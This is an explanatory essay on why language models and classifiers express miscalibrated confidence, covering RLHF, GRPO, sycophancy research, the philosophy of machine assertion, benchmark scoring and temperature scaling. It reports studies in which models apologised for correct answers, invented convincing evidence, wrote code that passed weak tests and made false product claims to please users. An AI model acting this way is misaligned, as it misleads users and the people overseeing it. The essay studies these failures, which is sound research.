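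Most developers then train the model further on people's judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually begin by training it on examples of good answers. People then pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs, and the developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. The developers then repeatedly adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

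Training on people's comparisons of answers can make a model overconfident even if nobody wants that. Suppose two answers make the same claim, but one starts with "I'm not certain". A rater who can't check the claim may find the unhedged answer more helpful. If 60% of raters prefer it, the reward model gives it a slightly higher score. The last stage of training then favours whatever scores highest, so it doesn't preserve the 60–40 split and can go on until hedged answers are rare. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the general process, in which repeated updates turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty.

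*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared generated answers that varied in assertiveness and found that raters preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgement of whether an answer contained errors. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on these preferences makes models more assertive. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that training on ratings produces systems that assert by default, because raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged one that is accurate.

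### Experiments on models trained for approval

The best-known early work is about sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user said an answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure, the assistants often apologised for correct answers. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also dropped correct answers after stating high confidence in them.

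Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training signal. They gathered 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest generated by OpenAI's GPT-4, and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that agreed persuasively. The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

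Training for approval doesn't always push confidence up. Van Zant's advisors gained by seeming competent and stuck to their high confidence figures, while an assistant trained to please may back down as soon as the user objects. Its certainty can depend on what the user already believes, and subtracting a fixed amount corrects this less well than it corrects exaggeration.

Human ratings are also only part of the cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured truthfulness as well as agreement, that some sycophancy existed before the reinforcement stage, and that optimising against the reward model increased some kinds and reduced others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further with three collections of human preferences. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came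 where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one built from judgements of similar answers and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward was passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

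| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but on the question task, evaluators became more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence. The trained models made more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. Their programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests.

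When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than chance on Wen's models, so unintended deception may leave different traces from deliberate deception.

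These evaluators judged arguments and code, not percentages. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of expressed certainty. In its experiment, a language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, acted as a shopping assistant for users who wanted a particular feature. The product data listed the feature as present, listed it as absent or left it out. When the data left it out, the original model described the feature as uncertain 62% of the time and claimed it was present 21% of the time. After the model was trained for immediate user satisfaction, those rates were 10% and 84.5%. When the data listed the feature as absent, false claims that it was present rose from 12% to 68% after the training.

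The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking about the feature as a multiple-choice question and reading the probability it gave to the first piece of the answer. Training weakened the link between this probability and what the assistant told the customer. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. The probability is only a proxy for belief, since it is itself an output that depends on the format of the question.

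### Overconfidence without human raters

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also writes how sure it is, that figure doesn't affect the reward, so the model loses no reward by writing 99% on every answer.

Even so, some training methods push confidence up. In GRPO, a popular one, the model produces several answers to the same question. The method compares each answer's score with the group's average, divides the difference by the spread of scores, and raises or lowers the probability of every word in the answer accordingly. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that this drives word probabilities towards certainty, including in answers that remain wrong. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026),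 models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate than models trained with log loss, but most of their confidence scores stayed close to 1. Log loss moved the scores closer to the true accuracy.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) isolates one cause of overconfidence using artificial events whose true probabilities the researchers had set. Models trained with GRPO learned to predict the highest available probability for any event more than 50% likely and the lowest for any event less than 50% likely. The average gap between prediction and reality was 0.24. It was under 0.01 for models trained with two other reinforcement methods, PPO and RLOO, or with GRPO without its usual rescaling of rewards.

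The arithmetic suggests why rescaling matters. If an event has a 70% chance and the reward is based on squared error, training nudges the forecast up the seven times in ten that the event happens, and down the other three. Near a forecast of 0.7, the downward nudges are larger, which offsets their being less frequent. Rescaling divides by the spread, which makes all the nudges about the same size. The more frequent upward nudges then push the forecast towards certainty, as happens with the forecaster paid q dollars in the earlier example. This technical choice can therefore produce the same exaggeration as a wish to impress clients.

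*Know When You're Wrong* blames PPO as well as GRPO, which seems to conflict with this result. Both can be true, because the paper's argument is about the probabilities a model gives its own words, whereas the models in the artificial test were trained to forecast events.

Developers can also reward honest confidence directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such reward, where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence:

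R = z − (c − z)²

A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.49 on average by stating 0.7 and 0.45 by stating 0.9, so the accurate figure again does better. But training can learn only from figures the model produces, so if it nearly always writes 95%, it gets little feedback that 60% would have scored better. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that this kind of reward pushed stated confidence towards the extremes, and that training answers and confidence separately gave a more even spread.

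### How overconfident are language models?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave five models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions and asked how likely their answers were to be right. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 percentage points (GPT-3.5). Their average confidence was similar, though their accuracy differed widely. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated their accuracy at 70%.

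Within each model, though, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in confidence came with about a 25-point drop in accuracy. A person who took 90% from these models at face value would be badly misled, but someone who knew the pattern could still learn something from whether a model gave 100% or 90%.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is less encouraging, and it tests newer models. For five of the six frontier models in the study, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably from model to model, so a confidence figure mainly indicated which model had produced it. The task, judging authors' ages from their writing, is narrow and unusual, and the result may not hold for questions where models do better.

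Neither experiment can show where the overconfidence comes from. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites work in which training on human preferences made overconfidence worse, but it also points to training text that contains far more successful answers than failures or expressions of doubt. A model could sound too sure because of the human ratings, the reinforcement method or the text it was first trained on.

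The overconfidence affects readers in any case. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, seeing a model's answer made people 6 to 7 points more accurate but also raised their overconfidence by 4 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 8 points instead, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

### The company's interest

Even if a model has no motive to sound sure, the company that sells it can have one. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use crowd ratings, including Chatbot Arena scores, both to train their models and to advertise them. A model can rise in such a ranking without getting better if its wrong answers become more convincing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites evidence that users prefer and trust sycophantic personal advice, which gives companies a commercial reason not to correct the sycophancy.

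This isn't evidence that companies set out to make their models sound surer than they should. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may not notice the problem, because they check answers by reading them and the answers are convincing. Some customers also test what they buy, and a programmer whose code keeps failing will probably stop trusting the model that wrote it. The commercial pressure to sound sure is likely to be strongest where users can't check the answers, as with personal advice.

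Companies can also pass on their interests through the instructions they give a model. Liang and colleagues gave several models prompts in which the assistant served both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial aims. Unverified claims rose by about 26 points in GPT-4o-mini and in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another language model judged the responses, but the result suggests that the same chatbot may sound surer on a retailer's website than elsewhere.

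### Does the difference from human advisors survive?

The case that a machine has no motive to sound sure is strongest for classifiers. A human advisor's exaggeration depends on who is listening and what they might pay. In Van Zant's experiments, advisors who earned nothing by being hired didn't inflate their confidence, and neither did those whose question was worded to be about the stock. When an advisor does inflate, the client sees the inflated figure but not the advisor's private estimate. A classifier trained on log loss has no separate private estimate. If its scores are too high, they are too high for every reader, and a test can measure by how much.

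Part of this argument extends to language models. Training ends before the conversation starts, so the model gets no reward for convincing a particular user. Developers can also change the reward, whereas Van Zant's advisors kept exaggerating when it cost them money. If a company grades the model's stated confidence against outcomes during training, users have a reason to believe that confidence, and they seldom have such a reason with a human consultant.

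The argument that the difference has shrunk rests on the effects of training for approval. Van Zant called the advisors' exaggeration strategic because their public figures were higher than their private ones. Liang and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model's probabilities implied and what it told customers, and the gap grew when they rewarded satisfaction. They argue that researchers should treat such a system as having an "effective intent", judged by the outcomes it favours. Others they cite think that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that the only intent is the designers'.

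This dispute matters more for blame than for deference. A user deciding whether to believe "I'm 95% sure" needs to know how often such statements are right, and a figure inflated by training is as misleading as one a consultant inflated on purpose. Clients can escape much of the exaggeration by following Van Zant's advice to choose advisors who don't earn more by winning business, but a chatbot's user can't remove a pressure that acted during training. That pressure may also affect answers that nobody stands to gain from.

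The evidence for this second case is still incomplete. The clearest experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and newer measurements on frontier models show that their stated confidence is inaccurate, but not that ratings caused this. Even so, anyone relying on a chatbot's stated confidence would need evidence that its developer had rewarded accurate confidence, and a chatbot's lack of human motives isn't such evidence.

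## What does a machine lose when it is confidently wrong?

Human advisors have a reason to inflate their confidence, but they also have a reason to hold it back, because a confident mistake can lose them clients, damage their reputation or get them sued. Some psychologists think this stake explains why people can sensibly believe confident strangers at all. If they are right, users have one less reason to believe a machine with nothing at stake, unless something else keeps its confidence in check.

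### Confidence as a commitment

Speakers can lie or exaggerate, so listeners have reason to ignore them unless something keeps them honest. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, propose that speakers keep communication honest by committing to their messages, which means accepting a penalty, such as having to give a refund or losing reputation, if a message proves unreliable. On this account, a speaker who sounds more confident commits more strongly, and listeners can infer that someone who takes that risk probably has good grounds for the claim.

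If this is right, confidence should backfire when the message is false. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident sender. When they learned that the advice was bad, they switched to trusting the unconfident sender more. Both senders had given the same advice, so accuracy can't explain the switch.

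Vullioud and colleagues also tested whether people punish anyone whose wrong advice they followed, regardless of why they followed it. In two experiments, participants chose between senders who differed in either confidence or competence. They followed the confident sender in one case and the competent sender in the other. Both turned out to be wrong, but the confident sender lost more trust. People seem to treat confidence as a kind of guarantee and competence only as a reason to listen.

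The loss of trust also depends on the speaker's evidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, use the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong car passenger because the passenger has an identical twin. In their experiments, a confident speaker who was wrong regained trust if the evidence had been strong, and one who was right lost trust if the evidence had been weak. When a classifier gives only a percentage, a reader can't tell whether a wrong prediction made at 95% was based on strong or weak evidence.

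### When "sure" carries information

A little arithmetic shows how a stake makes confidence informative. Suppose that an advisor can either say "I'm sure" or hedge. Hedging earns nothing. Saying "sure" earns g if the advisor is right and costs L if they are wrong. An advisor who thinks they have a chance p of being right can expect to earn

pg − (1 − p)L

by saying "sure". This is more than zero when p(g + L) is greater than L, so saying "sure" pays only if

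p > L / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8, so a listener who knows these payoffs can infer from the word "sure" that the advisor puts the chance above 80%. With L = 0, the threshold is 0, so every advisor says "sure" however weak the evidence is, and the word carries no information.

A very large stake is nearly as bad. With g = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 0.99, so an advisor who is 95% sure hedges just like one who is 55% sure. "Sure" is very informative but rare. The rest of the time, listeners can't tell good advice from guesses.

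The calculation also assumes that every mistake is discovered. If only one in four is, the expected loss from a mistake falls from 4 to 1 and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Confidence can itself reduce the expected loss, since Sah and colleagues' participants less often paid to check a confident advisor.

Even with a stake of the right size, advisors can only go by their own estimate of their chances, which may be wrong. Someone who thinks they are 90% likely to be right, when the true figure is 60%, will pass the 0.8 threshold and say "sure" in good faith.

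### Do stakes make human advisors accurate?

The evidence that stakes make confident people accurate is poor. Citing earlier research, Haran and Weisel describe the relation between advisors' confidence and accuracy as "weak to nonexistent". Van Zant's advisors kept exaggerating after they began to lose clients for it, which suggests that even a real penalty can fail to reduce confidence.

One reason may be that people often escape the penalty for overconfidence. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether overconfident people are penalized. In some, eyewitnesses who had been confident and wrong about one memory became less believable about others, and employers passed over job applicants who had exaggerated a skill. But in a 2013 study by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, overconfident people kept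 their status in a group even after the others saw how they had performed.

Tenney and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how people expressed their confidence. In five experiments, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one as possible collaborators or advisors, then learned how well each had performed. At first, confidence was an advantage however it was expressed. After learning that the confident person had performed poorly, participants rated that person below the cautious one if the overconfidence had been put into words. If it had been shown through posture or tone of voice, they still rated the confident person higher, unless the display was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved false. Tone of voice doesn't commit a speaker to a figure such as 95%, so the speaker can later deny having been sure.

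A machine's percentage is explicit, like a verbal claim, but one wrong answer doesn't show that 90% was too high, so there is still some room to deny that the machine was overconfident. That denial fails if the system gave 90% to 1,000 answers and got 300 of them wrong. Companies can keep records on that scale far more easily than consultants can.

The usual comparison between an accountable person and an unaccountable machine overstates the person's accountability. A human advisor's stake in being right deserves weight if mistakes are easy to trace and the advisor learns of them, as with a surveyor who approves a building that later cracks. It deserves much less weight when the advisor is forecasting the economy ten years ahead.

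### Can a machine commit itself to a claim?

Philosophers discuss this as a question about assertion, which means putting something forward as true and taking responsibility for it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think language models trained only to continue text fail the first requirement. Models that developers have trained further to be correct may pass it, but fail the second.

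Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that for Butlin and Viebahn, sanction requires that listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because a chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, for anything to be bad for it. They compare it with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints through a feedback button, which nobody would call punishment.

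Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a stronger conclusion from the philosopher Robert Brandom's work. For Brandom, making a claim commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and behaving accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, and then doesn't try to leave, hasn't really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady start from the widely held view that machines can't be responsible for what they do, and infer that machines can't be responsible for what they state either, so a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a human vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap.

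The opposing case rests largely on how chatbots behave. Williams and Bayne point out that a good chatbot will usually defend a claim when challenged, explain its reasons, avoid contradicting itself and retract the claim if it proves unsupported. Listeners expect the same of a person who makes an assertion. Williams and Bayne don't think this makes chatbots full asserters, so they propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", modelled on how children come to assert things.

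These behaviours don't show that a chatbot has a stake, though, because it loses nothing by them. A consultant who apologises admits a fault that the client may remember. The early assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested often apologised for correct answers. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots can't genuinely apologise, since they are neither the kind of speaker nor the kind of moral agent that an apology requires.

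People can be honest because they care about their listeners, as well as because they fear a loss. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, and that this is a form of respect that calls for respect in return. He thinks we don't owe language models such respect, and concludes that they aren't cooperative speakers. If he is right, a chatbot's user lacks two assurances that a patient may have from a doctor, who has a licence to lose and may also want the patient to get better.

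### Why a thermometer needs no stake

People trust thermometers without thinking that a thermometer loses anything when it is wrong. A technician checks the thermometer against a reference instrument to measure its error, and someone who knows that error can rely on the readings. If machine confidence is a reading of this kind, the argument about assertion may be irrelevant. Mallory (2025), in *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, extends the comparison to the models underlying chatbots.

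Sparrow and Flenady accept part of this reply. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no claim, but an observer can still infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks and the colour reliably go together. They also allow that someone with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works, if they have watched it perform reliably over time.

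A machine's track record can justify deference even if the machine asserts nothing. Suppose a hospital has checked 1,000 X-rays that its classifier scored near 0.9, and 900 of them showed pneumonia. A doctor who knows this has a strong reason to put the chance at about 90% for the next similar X-ray. The doctor still depends on whoever counted the cases to have done so honestly, and that person does have something to lose. Accountability is therefore still needed, but from the tester rather than the advisor.

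Testing also spares the listener from guessing at g and L, as anyone must who wants to interpret a consultant's "sure".

A test covers only the kinds of case that the tester tried. Outside those cases, listeners can be protected by an advisor having something to lose. A heart specialist who is asked about a rash has a reason to say "I don't know", because a confident guess could lead to a complaint. An X-ray classifier faces no such penalty for a confident answer about a photograph of a bicycle. Chatbots take questions on almost any subject, so a much larger share of their answers falls outside what anyone has tested.

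### The company as the one who pays

Someone else could suffer the loss in the machine's place. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, whose example is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The father is responsible for the request his daughter makes. By analogy, a chatbot speaks for the company that runs it.

The analogy is imperfect because the father knows what his daughter will ask for. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr stresses that chatbots learn from data and that no human fully controls or predicts what they will write. He also argues that an assertion creates a duty to a particular listener. If a friend says the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, the friend owes an explanation to the person they told. Löhr doesn't think this personal duty transfers neatly to a company that never took part in the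 conversation. Sparrow and Flenady add that it may be unfair to hold people responsible for claims they could not check.

Courts can make a company pay for a machine's error without deciding what the machine itself loses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website had told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, explained on another page of the website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

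OpenAI won a defamation case a year later, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A radio host had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned users about mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on what he read and lost money as a result.

Neither case concerned a stated percentage, and together they suggest that liability gives users only patchy protection. In the formula, L is the damages multiplied by the chance that a user notices the mistake, can prove a loss and sues. For an 800-dollar mistake, L is close to zero. A company can also reduce L by warning that answers may be wrong, even if its chatbot still writes "I'm 95% sure."

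A consultant with 20 clients feels the loss of one, while a company with millions of users barely notices. The company's reputation is likely to suffer only from a pattern of confident mistakes, and only if enough users find out. Even then, nothing changes for the user until the company retrains the model or corrects its output, whereas an embarrassed consultant can start hedging the same day.

A company that has tested its system could guarantee that at least 85% of the answers marked "90%" will be right, and pay its customers if fewer are. It would then have a stake in the system's accuracy without promising that any given answer is right, which no company can do. This would answer Sparrow and Flenady's worry about fairness, since the company would be vouching for a rate it can check.

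### Penalties for wrong answers in training and tests

Developers can also penalize wrong answers in training, or in the tests they use to compare models. Most current tests don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. The exception, WildBench, gave some credit for expressing uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained invented facts.

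Under such marking, L is 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70. Another model that gives the same 70 correct answers but guesses on the rest and gets 6 of them right scores 76. It ranks higher, even though it has also given 24 wrong answers that a user might believe. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and remark that people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

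They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With g = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the earlier threshold formula, L/(g + L), gives exactly t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 4 points at 0.8 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, the model that admits ignorance still scores 70, and the one that guesses scores 76 − 24 × 4 = −20.

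Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main tests that companies already compete on, because a model that does well on a separate test of honesty will still score worse on all the others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of right-or-wrong marking and names most of the same tests.

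A developer can get the same threshold by rewarding "I don't know" instead of penalising mistakes. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.8, answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 0.8. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tested such rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards that are too high would teach a model to abstain from questions it could answer, just as a very large L stops a human advisor from giving advice.

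Butlin and Viebahn would say that such a penalty isn't a stake, because losing points in training isn't bad for the model any more than recalibration is bad for the thermometer. But in Vullioud and colleagues' account, a stake matters to the listener only because it filters out weakly supported claims, so the user doesn't need the model to mind being wrong. If training has left a model answering only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, its answers carry the same information as "sure" from an advisor with g = 1 and L = 4.

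A penalty for wrong answers in training works only as far as the model can tell its good answers from its guesses, and it trains the model when to answer, not necessarily how to give an accurate percentage. A doctor also stands to lose more when the patient is in greater danger, whereas the trained penalty is the same for a wrong birthday as for a wrong drug dose, unless the instructions set a different threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but think this impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. Users also can't tell from an answer which penalties a developer applied.

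### Do people punish machine errors more than human ones?

The senders in Vullioud and colleagues' and Tenney and colleagues' studies were people. The evidence on machines comes from research on algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants saw forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

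*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but bad advice reduced people's use of an automated advisor more than their use of a human one. Jones and colleagues' chatbot also lost more influence than the human advisors did when its record was mixed, although it started with more. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect may treat its first mistake as a sign that it is broken, but excuse a person's first mistake as bad luck.

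None of these experiments varied how confident the machine sounded, so they don't show whether a program that was wrong after giving a probability of 95% would lose more trust than one that had given 60%. Commitment theory offers no clear prediction. If people punish confident advisors for breaking a guarantee, they might excuse a machine that can't give one. But if they are only revising their view of how reliable the advisor is, a confident mistake should reduce their trust in a machine as much as in a person.

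Treating machines more harshly doesn't make up for their having nothing to lose. A human forecaster who loses a client may hedge next time, but a fixed model will keep giving the same scores. The person who abandons the model bears the consequences, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who did so often chose a less accurate human instead.

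## Can a machine's confidence be corrected after training?

A fixed classifier doesn't become less confident after a run of confident mistakes, but engineers can correct its scores without changing the classifier. The most common correction adjusts the scores using a single number, chosen from a set of labelled cases. It works well as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones, which is a safer assumption for a hospital's X-rays than for the questions people ask a chatbot.

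### Why trained networks become overconfident

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared LeNet, a small image classifier designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on photographs from 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

Large networks are probably overconfident because they are trained to minimize log loss only on the training cases, which they can learn almost perfectly. Once a network gets nearly all of those cases right, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its scores for the correct labels. A score of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.105, while 0.99 gives 0.010. The scores therefore climb towards 1, which suits the training cases but is too high for new ones, where the network still makes mistakes.

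In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse. A developer who cares mostly about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep training even as the probabilities get worse. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in networks with more layers, wider layers or weaker penalties on large parameters, though they don't claim that these features cause it.

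### Temperature scaling

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw numbers by a constant T, the temperature, before the usual formula turns them into scores:

score for category i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … )

If there are only two categories, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the score depends only on the difference between the two raw numbers. Statisticians call this difference the logit, and the formula becomes

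score = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit/T))

A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.98 at a temperature of 1, which leaves scores unchanged. A temperature of 2 halves the logit to 2 and lowers the score to 0.88.

To choose the temperature, engineers need cases that the classifier didn't train on and whose right answers they know. Suppose the classifier gave a score of 0.98 to 100 such cases and was right on 88 of them:

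| Temperature | Score shown | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of 2 because the score then equals the observed accuracy. Real data contain many different scores, so a program searches for the single temperature that gives the lowest loss across all of them.

Temperature scaling changes the level of the scores but not their order. Three X-rays with logits of 4, 2 and 1 have scores of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, which become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. If the classifier is wrong about the first X-ray, that X-ray still has the highest score. So the correction can improve calibration, but it can't improve sensitivity. (With more than two categories, the classifier's answer to each case stays the same, but two cases with similar scores can swap places.)

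Guo and colleagues measured the improvement with expected calibration error. They grouped answers by score, took the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The error fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network. A more flexible method, with about 10,000 adjustable parameters, raised the error to 25.5% because it fitted too closely to only 5,000 labelled images.

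*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that expected calibration error depends on how researchers group the predictions, and that a system that gives the same uninformative score every time can look good on it. The paper therefore relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Temperature scaling relies on new cases coming from the same population as the labelled ones. Even a simple difference between the two populations, called a distribution shift, can make a corrected score badly wrong.

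Suppose engineers fit the correction at a hospital where half of the X-rays show pneumonia, and 88% of the X-rays that score 0.88 there do show it. A clinic that screens people without symptoms then adopts the classifier, and only one in ten of its X-rays shows pneumonia. A probability of 0.88 means odds of about 7.3 to 1. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1 at the hospital but 1 to 9 at the clinic, so the right odds at the clinic are 7.3/9, or about 0.81 to 1. That is a probability of 0.45, but the classifier still shows 0.88.

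Someone who knows the clinic's rate can correct every score in this way if pneumonia looks the same on both sets of X-rays. If the mix of images has changed instead, engineers can give more weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this works only if a given image still implies the same chance of disease and the labelled set covers the kinds of image the clinic now receives. The clinic would have to collect some outcomes of its own to be sure that a given image still implies the same chance of disease.

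Corrections become less reliable as the data shifts further from what the machine was trained on. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), they made recent image classifiers much better calibrated on familiar and mildly corrupted images, but helped far less as the corruption increased. Under severe shifts, they sometimes left the scores worse calibrated than no correction at all. This could happen if a classifier is too cautious on familiar images, because the correction would raise its scores while corruption lowered its accuracy.

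### Calibration of current language models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for probabilities on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. This 9-point gap is much smaller than the 20 to 60 points that Sun and colleagues found, though the two studies used different questions.

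The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading questions, so their errors partly cancel in the average. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age of death. The models also stated the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which the researchers compared with the true chance from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the true chance was about 10%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

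Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have long found it in people, whose confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. It limits what a simple correction can do. Subtracting nine points from every answer would fix the models' average but lower the 80.5% to 71.5%, even further from 92%. A rule that lowered low figures and raised high ones would help with the life-expectancy questions but would probably make the models' confidence less accurate on the logic problems, where it was already too high.

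On the life-expectancy questions, the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 original multiple-choice questions, which were kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions could not be answered without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

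Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and always says 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

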